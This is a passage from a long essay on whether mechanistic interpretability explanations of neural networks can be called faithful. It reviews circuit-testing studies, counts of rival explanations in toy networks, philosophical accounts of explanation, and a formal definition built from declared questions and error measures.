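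Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how little this kind of control can establish. In a much smaller Qwen model, Yavuz picked 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities, such as whether the answer was Paris or Stockholm. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions, and the reduction was 24% on 10 new questions.

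When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the model's answer didn't change. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so they couldn't be carrying information specific to Paris, although the neurons had seemed to encode knowledge of capitals. The model needs these neurons to have roughly their usual value, and zero is far from it. Testing a claim about what the neurons encode requires swapping activations between questions rather than comparing the neurons with random ones.

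### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, apply statistical tests to six known circuits. Two come from Tracr programs, so the right answer is known. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained transformers. These continue repeated sequences (the induction circuit), choose a name (the IOI circuit), pick a year later than a given one, and complete the documentation of a piece of code. The three strictest tests are:

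- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the performance of whatever remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a useless edge. Since nobody knows in advance which edges are useless, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and measure what happens when they remove one of its edges.

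The two compiled circuits behaved as they should. Of the four circuits from trained models, the induction circuit passed two tests and the documentation circuit passed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges from each of two circuits with little effect on how well it approximated the model.

A circuit passes these tests unless the researchers find evidence against it, so testing on fewer prompts makes passing easier. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much. A circuit that is far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the other half would pass, while one that is always slightly weaker than the model would fail.

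Shi and colleagues also offer more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random circuits, and conclude that the published ones are far from random. But beating random circuits is a low standard for a circuit found by searching. Drori's circuit for the nonsense pronoun task would surely beat random circuits at that task too. Running the same search on a randomised network would be a fairer control, because it would have the same chance of finding a circuit that performs well by luck.

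### Counting every explanation of a small network

Two incompatible explanations might both pass all of these tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence could in principle determine its value, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this idea to explanations of networks. It uses networks so small that a computer can check every candidate explanation.

The main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

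They began with circuits, running every possible subset of the network on its own and keeping those that always gave the right answer. For each circuit they kept, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also began with algorithms and used interchange interventions to test where the network might run them. One of the two algorithms they tried checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the same network, and there were 159 ways to place them.

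As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

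These counts probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has very few answers to get right, even with a little noise added to the inputs. Some of the explanations also look like the same one under different names. In an example from the appendix, one formula for XOR is "not both, and at least one", and another is "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons with opposite labels, so they differ only in whether a neuron is said to signal "both" by being on or "not both" by being off.

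But it would be hard to explain away all 45,543 this way. The two algorithms that passed the interchange test compute different intermediate values, so someone who knew only one of them would understand the network differently from someone who knew only the other. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

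### Too little evidence or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too thin to choose between them. For example, ordinary data can't show which of two identical inputs a model reads. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. More data of the same kind doesn't help here either, because every one of these pathways is a true cause and will pass a test of whether it is sufficient.

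A tiny network from the same paper shows this. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit test sets everything outside the circuit to 0, so the circuits with only A, only B, and both nodes all pass perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both nodes, which is the only complete description, and leaves the other two tied. No general preference for simplicity can break this tie, because A and B play identical roles.

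Interventions can tell these explanations apart. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only B implies that A doesn't matter, so it predicts 0. In the same way, setting B to 1 refutes the explanation that mentions only A. Only the circuit with both A and B fits both results. Here a better test singled out one explanation, but only because we already knew where to intervene.

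In language models, the second pathway may be inactive until the first fails, as with GPT-2 Small's backup name movers. McGrath and others found similar compensation in later layers of other models and called it the hydra effect. An ablation test can then badly underestimate the importance of the component that normally does the job, because removing it has little effect.

Backup heads are a slightly different case from A and B. Philosophers distinguish two assassins who both hit their target from one who hits it while a second waits in case the first misses. In the second case, only the shot that was fired belongs in an account of how the victim died. Similarly, someone who asks why GPT-2 chose "Mary" on an ordinary prompt could leave out the backups. But someone who wants to stop the model from doing the task by deleting a few heads needs to include them.

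### What each kind of test adds

Adding tests can only rule out explanations. Another small example shows the difference between observation, intervention and counterfactual tests, which helps in choosing what kind to add.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. One node, A, holds a copy of x1. The network outputs x2 if A matches x1, and the opposite of x2 if it doesn't. In ordinary use A always matches x1, so the output is always x2. Someone proposes the explanation "the network outputs x2, and A has no effect".

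| Test | What happens | Does the explanation survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: compare outputs on ordinary inputs | The output is x2 every time | Yes |
| Intervention: set A to 1 on all inputs and compare the average output | The network outputs 1 half the time, as predicted | Yes |
| Counterfactual: take one input, change A, and compare the output with what it was before | On x1 = 0, x2 = 1, the output changes from 1 to 0 | No |

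The intervention affects individual outputs, but the changes cancel out in the average. The counterfactual test detects them because it measures what would have happened on the same input if A had been different. Interchange interventions also detect them when researchers score each input separately, but a circuit's average logit difference doesn't.

Even counterfactual tests fail to rule out rival explanations if the researcher runs too few of them or intervenes in the wrong places. The two XOR algorithms both passed every interchange intervention that applied to them. In a network the size of a language model, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

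### Two halves of the same group

Toy networks with spare neurons may be unusually bad cases, so it matters whether the same thing happens in models that people use. Yavuz returned to the *Lion King* riddle, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", with three language models of one to two billion parameters. To answer it, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Each model could answer about half of the 20 questions of this kind.

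For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they take when the model reads only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually moved the model's preference from the final answer (Scar) to the intermediate one (Simba). The same change to 12 random neurons never had this effect. Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all.

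Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone on 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

These models may not have two separate mechanisms for the same answer, because two groups of neurons that share nothing can each change the answer within a single mechanism. Suppose six neurons each lower the model's preference for "Scar" over "Simba" by 1 logit. If the preference starts at 2.5, any three of them will change the answer, so there are 20 smallest subsets and 10 pairs that share nothing. If the mechanism is the same but the preference starts at 3.5, four neurons are necessary, and any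 two groups of four out of six must overlap.

The data fit this reading fairly well. Adding up the neurons' individual effects predicted most of the variation between subsets, and few pairs of neurons interacted. Separate subsets were also much more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They appeared on 13 of 15 questions where the initial preference was below 4 logits, and on 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the study is small, so this is only suggestive. Still, it suggests that there can be many correct answers to which neurons changed the model's answer, even when there is only one correct account of how those neurons affect it.

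The group also can't just be storing "Simba". Inserting values from an unrelated question typically reduced the preference for the right answer by 85–92%, so a good part of the effect comes from disrupting the model.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes a similar argument about whole circuits. In its copying task, a model is given a list of unrelated words in which a short sequence appears twice, and has to continue the second occurrence as the first one continued. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they are in the model's training data, then made prompts from each band and from a mix of words. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each of these five word sets in each of five Pythia models, extracting 75 circuits.

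Differences in their edges made the circuits for rare and common words look like different mechanisms, but in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, most of the difference came from the search and not from the words. Two circuits from different frequency bands shared only 37% of their combined edges, and two from the same band shared only 39%.

The researchers then tested whether the differences affected accuracy. They took the edges that ACDC had selected for only one band and added them to the edges common to every band. In the largest model, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from, and in the smallest model it was still 81%. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets of prompts recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers call the apparent difference "phantom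 specialization".

To check whether the tests were too weak to detect two mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task that requires two. One cue at the start of the prompt signals that the model should copy a word from the text, and another signals that it should ignore the text and use a memorised table. In six of these transformers, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. In those six, circuits for different rules shared only 21% of their edges, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is the reverse of a random-network control, because it checks that a method can find a difference that exists. Every study that reports "no difference" ought to include such a check.

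I find the case for one mechanism convincing here, though some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. Good transfer between bands shows that the circuits give the same outputs, but different mechanisms can do that too, just as two different sorting algorithms return the same list. The researchers also swapped activations between bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time. But they made the swap at the layer where it worked best, which was often close to the last, and the activation there may contain little more than the finished answer. The shared edges are better evidence. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of copying belonged to the part that every band shared.

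The result also has limits. The task has only one plausible method, and the circuits describe connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, so they would miss differences in processing inside a head. A smaller repeat on whether a verb agrees with its subject gave similar results, apart from a slight advantage for the circuits' own band in one of the five models. The differences between circuits may well be real for choosing a name, where a circuit from one word order can fail on the other. Yavuz also mentions that Chen and others (2026) found structurally different but faithful circuits for the same task in large language models, including one in which no single edge was indispensable.

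So a rival circuit may be a second pathway, a different description of the same pathway, or an artifact of the search. Removing circuits can help to tell these apart. In the copying study, removing any one circuit cut accuracy to zero or almost zero. A complete spare elsewhere in the model would have prevented this, so the 75 circuits can't be independent copies. They could still contain alternative routes around a common core. To find out, someone would have to remove several circuits' optional edges together and see whether the model can still copy.

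Even then, we would need to know when two explanations count as the same. Sun and Toneva say that two are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They found that this definition fails unless someone first chooses a level of detail, which is why they use the word "interpretation" instead of "algorithm". The copying circuits are probably one explanation at the level of attention heads, but they are 75 different explanations at the level of single edges.

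## Can faithfulness be a fact about the network alone?

Researchers may have to choose a level of detail before they can count explanations, but their choice doesn't change what a network does. A machine running bubble sort is not running selection sort, no matter who asks. If a bank's model ignores an applicant's postcode, an explanation that attributes a rejection to the postcode is false, even if both the bank and the applicant find it useful. This supports the view that the network alone determines which explanations are faithful, and that people only choose which of the true ones they want to hear.

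### An explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop this view in most detail. They contrast it with treating a network as an oracle, which never gives reasons but which we might trust because of its record. A network that generalises well must have found regularities in its training data, and these leave structure in its internal computations. For example, someone who has recorded a pendulum's position thousands of times can replace those measurements with an equation and a starting position. A network that predicts the pendulum's position well has presumably also found something shorter than the full list. That structure is the reason for the network's predictions, whether or not anyone has described it.

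The "ur-explanation" is their name for the idealised explanation of a network's behaviour on some distribution of inputs, in terms of this learned structure. (The German prefix "ur-" means "original".) An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Their formal definition compares activations:

for inputs x from the distribution D, at every layer i: sᵢ(x) ≈ aᵢ(x)

Here aᵢ(x) is the network's activation at layer i, and sᵢ(x) is the activation the explanation implies. This criterion correctly rules out "it runs selection sort" as an explanation of the bubble-sort machine, because the two procedures can produce different lists after the first pass.

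They also restrict what counts as a representation, using three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about some property, the network must use that information in its task, and swapping in activations from another input must be able to make the network mistake one case for another. The activations of a BERT with random weights met the first condition, because a probe could read sentiment from them, but they can't meet the second because the network performs no task.

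### Would success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that ur-explanations exist by adapting the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend scientific theories. For example, relativity makes predictions accurate enough for satellite navigation. This would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth, so the theory is probably close to the truth, and the things it describes probably exist.

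They use this argument twice. First, networks predict new data so well that their representations probably correspond to real things in the world. Second, it would be a strange coincidence if a researcher's explanation correctly predicted the activations at each layer, including when somebody intervenes, but was far from the ur-explanation.

The argument about researchers' explanations has some force, because an explanation that has to predict every layer can fail in many more ways than one that predicts only outputs. But it depends on false explanations rarely succeeding. Natural language autoencoders trained from deliberately false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as those trained from ordinary ones, and flexible alignment maps scored over 80% on a random network. So false explanations can readily pass some popular tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly accept this, and say in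 a footnote that the significance levels researchers use for circuits may be much too weak to establish faithfulness.

They also claim that each network's ur-explanation is unique. They refer readers to an appendix for the argument, but there they only assert uniqueness in the closing summary. The no miracles argument doesn't establish uniqueness either, because it gives a reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly true, not that only one explanation can succeed. Two incompatible algorithms for XOR passed every interchange intervention in the same small network, and the argument supports both equally. A better test might eliminate one of them, but a defender who assumes that it must is already assuming that only one explanation is right.

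### Facts or descriptions?

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether explanations are things in the world or descriptions of them. *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (Craver, 2014) defends the "ontic" view that they are things in the world. A lecturer explains the action potential, the electrical pulse in a nerve cell, by giving information to a class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions explains it in a different sense, by producing the pulse, and would do so even if nobody had discovered the ions. If the lecturer taught that tiny black holes in the cell produce the pulse, the students could learn the lecture perfectly and still have only an illusion of understanding.

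Descriptions are therefore good partly because they capture the ontic explanation, and accurate predictions aren't enough. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published equations that accurately describe how a nerve cell's membrane changes its conductance during a pulse. As they acknowledged, the equations didn't explain why it changes. Scientists could explain that only after they discovered channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage. The equations were behaviourally faithful but didn't describe the mechanism.

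Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations to be "ontic", but they mean only that an explanation should refer to real parts of the network. For Craver, an ontic explanation isn't a description, so it can't be accurate, abstract or incomplete. The ur-explanation doesn't fit either sense well. If it is the network's own computation, it is a fact, but it includes every multiplication and hasn't been idealised. If it is an idealised account, something has to determine what it leaves out.

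Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, raise a similar dilemma for ontic accounts in general. The causes in the world are particular events, but scientists mostly want to explain kinds of event. A complete record of GPT-2 Small's run on one prompt lists a real chain of causes. The statement that the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one covers thousands of runs that differ in almost every number, which makes it more explanatory but also makes it a description. A defender could reply that explanations are descriptions constrained by the facts, but Wright and van Eck say this concedes the debate, since their side already believes it.

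The concession matters little here, because a fact can make a description false without being an explanation itself. Relevance is a harder problem for the view that faithfulness is a fact about the network alone, because even for Craver it always depends on what we want to explain. He imagines Ike, a bookie who belongs to a gang, plays guitar and idolises Johnny Ramone. Ike's gang membership helps explain why he is a bookie, and his admiration for Ramone helps explain his guitar playing, but neither fact is relevant to Ike in general. Bokulich goes further in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), arguing that scientists explain a representation of a phenomenon, framed within a particular research project, before they explain anything in the world.

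Craver's position is that we choose the phenomenon, and the world then determines what explains it. This is enough to challenge the strongest version of the view that faithfulness is a fact about the network alone. It also fits the compiled network X-Proportion, where the disputed edge belonged in the answer to one question about the network but not another.

### What counts as a close match?

The formal definition also leaves open the choice of distribution D. On lists of two numbers, bubble sort and selection sort hold the same list after every pass, so "it runs selection sort" is a faithful explanation of the bubble-sort machine, but the same explanation is false on lists of four numbers. The definition also compares activations only on inputs from D. If two neurons hold the same value on all of those inputs, an explanation can predict every activation and still be wrong about which neuron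 the next layer reads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say elsewhere that the causal structure has to match too. Interventions could then expose the error, but someone would have to choose which interventions count.

"Closely match" also requires a way to measure distance. Suppose a layer's activation is (100, 1), and later layers use only the second number. One explanation predicts (100, 0) and another predicts (90, 1). Their squared errors are 1 and 100, so the first looks better, even though it gets the second number wrong and the other gets it right.

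A defender can reasonably reply that we should measure distance by how much each error changes what later layers do. This measure correctly favours (90, 1). But the weights don't determine whether an explanation that causes a tiny error on every prompt is closer to the network than one that causes a disastrous error on one prompt in a million.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely accept this point. They cite *Dmitry's Koan*, Dmitry Vaintrob's claim that we can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that we need a metric to define precision, and that the choice of metric depends on the interpreter's values. This is hard to reconcile with a single ur-explanation, unless the ur-explanation is a target that people approach by different measures.

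A correct explanation can also fail a layer-by-layer comparison because it is coarse. The main explanation of how GPT-2 Small chooses a name has three steps, but the network has 12 layers, and the explanation uses terms like "John appears twice" rather than lists of activations. To compare the two, we would need a map from the explanation's terms to the network's numbers, and Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit. The number of layers may not be important either. If we insert a layer that passes on its input unchanged, the network still uses the same algorithm, but an explanation with one step per layer no longer matches it layer by layer.

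Finally, a copy of the network matches it perfectly by any measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a full record of the network's computation on one input the "straightforward explanation". This record proves that the network gives this output for this input, but they don't usually count it as a good explanation. The copy is faithful, so it isn't a counterexample to their definition, but it shows that faithfulness alone can't tell us which explanation to look for.

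### Preferring the simpler explanation

Another standard could make that choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a set of explanatory virtues, which they define as qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They include simplicity, unification (connecting many separate observations) and fruitfulness (predicting data that nobody had when they proposed the explanation). A good explanation should also be hard to vary, which means that no small edit improves this score:

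score = log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation

A hypothesis that wrongly includes idle neurons can pass causal scrubbing. The score penalizes this error, because removing those neurons from the hypothesis makes it simpler without making it less accurate.

The same score can compare whole explanations, but whether it rules out the copy depends on how much behaviour we require the explanation to cover. Suppose a network has 100 million weights of 16 bits each, so a copy takes 1.6 billion bits. Another explanation takes only 1 million bits, but its errors add half a bit per prediction. Over a million predictions, the errors add 500,000 bits, and the shorter explanation scores far better than the copy. Beyond about 3.2 billion predictions, the copy scores better.

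Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. One measure is the number of entities in an explanation, and another is description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with a single feature from a dictionary of a million, and another uses two features from a dictionary of 500. The first description uses fewer features but is longer, because naming one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits, while naming two out of 500 takes about 18.

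Larger autoencoders tend to split a feature into narrower ones, and it isn't obvious where the splitting should stop. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead of the number of active features gives a principled stopping point, though they regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question. Williams and colleagues doubt that splitting is a problem, since a mechanism can have parts that are themselves mechanisms. A neuron firing is one step in a brain circuit and also the result of ion channels opening and closing, and neither level is more real than the other.

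Compact proofs are the most promising of the methods that Ayonrinde and Jaburi review, and they rely less on taste. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some amount. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy but take an enormous amount of computation. This corresponds to using the copy as the explanation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with a guarantee nearly as strong. A computer can measure both the strength of the guarantee and the work needed to check it. But someone still has to decide how to trade one off against the other, and nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

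### Parts that cross layers

In a later paper with Ayonrinde as a co-author, Gauderis and colleagues repair the definition in two ways. They stop treating layers as the units of computation, since one layer can sometimes do the work of several, or several the work of one. They divide the network into components, which may cross layers, and require the explanation to contain enough detail to rebuild what each component does, within some tolerance. They then prefer the shortest explanation that meets this requirement. Faithfulness is thus a minimum requirement, and a short explanation that fails it is still rejected. A copy of the network meets the requirement, but any shorter explanation that also meets it is preferred.

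One example of the search for shorter descriptions uses a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each component or connection takes 16.

| Description of the classifier | Length |
|---|---|
| One block that computes everything | 2,096 bits |
| Separate animal and colour parts, with a connection from the animal pathway to the colour part | 1,824 bits |
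| The same parts without that connection | 1,744 bits |

The colour part doesn't need the connection, so removing it shortens the description without changing what the classifier does. The shorter description also makes it easier to see that the network handles animals and colours separately.

This is a clear improvement on matching layers, but it doesn't make faithfulness a fact about the network alone. Gauderis and colleagues say that the choice of distance makes faithfulness "relative rather than absolute". The length of an explanation is also partly subjective. Anyone can count weights and connections, but how much explanation a component needs in human terms depends on what the reader already knows.

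Attribution-based parameter decomposition combines the same ingredients in a practical method. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Sharkey describes splitting a network's weights into components that meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, the network should use as few as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. The network determines the sum, but countless sets of components have that sum, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4, so the choice among them depends on the preference for few, simple components.

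### Stronger tests instead of a definition

Perhaps researchers don't need to finish the definition first. A researcher who worked on the weight-sparse transformers makes this case for ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which aims to understand networks fully. Developers have made AI systems far more capable without agreeing on a definition of general intelligence, because they could measure progress. Interpretability researchers can measure progress too, by replacing activations with ones simulated from written descriptions and checking whether the model still performs well, or by testing circuits with causal scrubbing.

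All of these tests have flaws, but this researcher doesn't think that is what holds the field back. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so researchers start with weaker tests and move on to stronger ones. When they find a flaw in a test, they can replace it. Success would produce explanations that distinguish between hypotheses that outward behaviour can't, and knowledge that is more likely to apply to future models.

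This is a sensible way to do research, and a good answer to anyone who wants a perfect definition before the work starts. It is less convincing as a way to avoid the definition, because "stronger" isn't always well defined. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each catch errors that the other misses. If a new method does better on one test and worse on the other, somebody has to decide which error matters more. The comparison with AI capabilities is also imperfect, because a model that solves a maths problem has solved it however we define intelligence, while an explanation that passes a test may still be false.

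A commenter on the argument objects to the goal of full understanding. The commenter argues that if full understanding means a person can answer any question about a model, it is impossible, because models contain far more detail than anyone can hold in their head. Letting the person look up the relevant details for each question doesn't solve this, because they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model would change the answer, which requires accounting for all the detail again.

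An approximate argument might be enough, but self-repair and negative heads have made the critic less optimistic about those. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. If a backup head adds 1.5 when the first is removed, the logit falls by only 0.5, not the 2 someone might reasonably expect, and nobody could have predicted this from the first head alone. The critic supports much of the research, but asks why anyone would still call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic after settling for approximate answers to particular questions.

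This objection is about what people can know about a network, not what is true of it. As Craver says, a phenomenon may be too complex for anyone to understand and still have an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that networks aren't this complex, and conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour through explanations whose length grows more slowly than the number of weights. They offer no argument for this, but say that interpretability research would face insurmountable obstacles if it were false. Even if it is true, somebody has to set the standard for "most of what matters", because an explanation short enough to read will leave something out.

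## What has to be declared before faithfulness is defined?

Suppose an auditor asks whether an explanation of a bank's lending model is faithful, and the bank replies that it depends on the purpose. The bank could mean any of three things by "purpose":

- The behaviour is the set of inputs and outputs that the explanation covers, such as decisions on mortgages but not on credit cards.
- The questions are what the explanation has to answer about that behaviour, together with how far wrong its answers can be.
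- The use is what somebody will do with the explanation, such as fix the model, defend it in court or appeal against a rejection.

An argument that faithfulness depends on the question being asked doesn't show that it depends on what the explanation is used for. People who use explanations for different purposes can ask the same question. A regulator and an engineer may both want to know whether a decision would have changed if the applicant's postcode had been different. One use can also lead to different questions. A regulator looking for discrimination could ask whether the model reads the postcode at all, or whether people from some postcodes get rejected more often for any reason.

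Moshkovitz and colleagues want definitions of explainability to start from what an explanation is for, such as debugging or auditing. They had a language model classify the claims in 617 papers on explainability from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% gave any formal definition of what explanations should achieve. This is good evidence that researchers rarely say what they are aiming at. But when Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss faithfulness itself, they require an explanation to be consistent with the model, or with the particular behaviour it is about, without mentioning its use. In their account, the use mainly determines what an explanation needs besides faithfulness, such as completeness or robustness.

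In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue for declaring the behaviour and the questions. They want researchers to specify what they are explaining precisely enough to tell what kind of structure an explanation has to capture, and to ask how much each result depends on how they measured it. In one of their examples, silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only temporary problems. Whether a finch needs this region to sing therefore depends on whether the question is about the immediate effect or about singing after recovery. Either answer is a fact about the finch that doesn't depend on what the neuroscientist plans to do with it.

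### A task in three parts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this idea into a formal definition. The thing to be explained is a network together with a distribution of inputs, so the researcher has to choose the behaviour before anything else. An interpretability task then has three parts:

- The query distribution, μ, is the set of questions, weighted by how much each counts. A question can be about what the network does when left alone, or about what it would do if someone changed an activation.
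- The admissible explanations, E, are the candidates. They could be all possible circuits, for example, or all linear probes.
- The error measure, D, is how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.

Each explanation e in E gets a score, and lower is better:

L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest score. If several tie, the task doesn't identify a single explanation, and the researchers recommend reporting all of them. If even the lowest score is high, no admissible explanation describes the network well. The definition therefore ranks explanations but doesn't set a maximum score for calling one faithful, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer also has to declare a tolerance.

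Interchange intervention accuracy fits this definition. Each question is a swap, and all swaps count equally. E contains the possible ways to match an algorithm's variables to parts of the network. D is 0 if the algorithm predicts the network's output after the swap and 1 if it doesn't. L is then the share of swaps that fail, and the accuracy is 1 − L. If 93 of 100 swaps succeed, L is 0.07.

For circuit faithfulness, E contains the possible circuits, and the question is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs. A circuit's answer is its output when everything outside it is ablated, and D measures the difference between that output and the full network's. Changing the ablation changes every circuit's answer, which is one reason the choice of ablation can determine which circuit looks best.

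Some disputes about faithfulness scores arise because people are asking different questions. In the earlier example of a circuit tested on two prompts, the error is 0.5 if we ask only about the average logit difference, but it averages 1.5, three times as much, if we ask about each prompt separately. The circuit is the same in both cases. The two kinds of Shapley value differ for a similar reason, since they are calculated from what the model would output under different assumptions about the missing inputs.

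### Three explanations of one network

A very small example shows how much depends on the questions. Olah's toy network computes |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with one neuron for each term. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and D is the absolute difference between two answers. We have three explanations:

- A says that the network outputs |x|. It mentions no internal parts, so it predicts the same output whatever we do to the neurons.
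- B lists both neurons and says that the network adds their outputs.
- C says that the network outputs x. It doesn't mention internal parts either.

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output on positive inputs? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What is the output on all inputs? | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| What is it if we delete the second neuron? | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| What is it if we reverse the sign of the second neuron's output? | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

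When x is −0.6, the intact network outputs 0.6 and C predicts −0.6, so the error is 1.2. The average error over negative inputs is 1, and half the inputs are negative, so C scores 0.5. If we delete the second neuron, the network outputs 0 for every negative input. When x is −0.6, A still predicts 0.6 and C still predicts −0.6, so both are off by 0.6. If we reverse the second neuron's sign instead, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so C is right and A is wrong.

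C is therefore perfect for someone who cares only about positive inputs, but the worst of the three for someone who cares about all ordinary inputs. It also does better than A on the sign reversal. Suppose the sign reversal has weight w, which nothing inside the network determines, and ordinary behaviour on all inputs has weight 1 − w. A then scores 0.5w and C scores 0.5(1 − w), where lower is better, so A is more faithful when w is below one half, and C when it is above.

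A realist, who thinks that the network alone determines which explanation is faithful, can reply that no explanation does better than B, however we weight the four questions. B answers all of them correctly because it describes the parts that the network has. On this view, a purpose only determines how much of B somebody needs. Someone who never looks inside the network needs only A, which leaves out the neurons but is true of the intact network. C is false, although it gives the right output on half the inputs. The realist is right about this network, and declaring a purpose can't make C's answer for −0.6 correct.

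But B wins because it is a complete copy of a network with two neurons. A complete copy of a language model would also win on every question, but nobody could learn anything by reading it. So people have to choose among shorter explanations that each get something wrong, as A and C do, and that choice depends on the weights.

Another explanation gets all four answers in the table right, as B does. In it, the second neuron computes 2ReLU(−x) and the network weights this neuron by 0.5. The explanation fails only if we set the second neuron to a particular value. If we set it to 1, the network outputs ReLU(x) + 1, but the explanation predicts ReLU(x) + 0.5. Most people would regard the difference as a change of units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows for such cases by asking for a unique explanation only "up to permissible symmetries", but somebody still has to decide which symmetries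 are permissible.

An exact explanation can also do worse than a simpler one if the questions are about the network's future behavior. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that judges whether two objects are the same, and gets it right except for one pair. An exact explanation would include this exception in the algorithm. A simpler one would be that the network compares the objects and makes a mistake on that pair. The exact explanation predicts the current outputs better, but the simpler one may better predict what happens after more training, especially if the system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

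### Chosen questions, objective answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right kind of description depends on a person's purposes. It cites the philosopher Angela Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) for this, as do Geiger and colleagues for their claim that good explanations suit the goals of the people who use them. But once someone has fixed the task, finding the best explanation is "an objective inference problem". Similarly, the largest country in the world is Russia by area and India by population, and once someone has chosen the measure, the answer is a matter of fact.

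This argument supports only the need to declare the behaviour and the questions, although the word "purposes" is broader. How somebody plans to use an explanation can influence which questions they ask. For example, a person who only wants to describe a network can ask about its ordinary behaviour, whereas a person who wants to control it has to ask what happens after an intervention. But the use doesn't appear in the formula, so a company defending its model and a campaigner suing the company would have to accept the same score for the same task.

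The researchers also think that realists can accept their definition. A realist who wants to find a network's true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and whether the evidence can do this depends on which questions people ask. That is a fair point about evidence, but a realist could reply that it isn't about faithfulness, because the toy network had two neurons before anybody thought of deleting one. The disagreement is then about whether L defines faithfulness or only measures it. The measuring view is natural for B, which is right about everything. It is harder to maintain for A and C, because no further fact about the network would settle which of them is closer to the truth, which is what L is supposed to measure.

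### Explanations as answers

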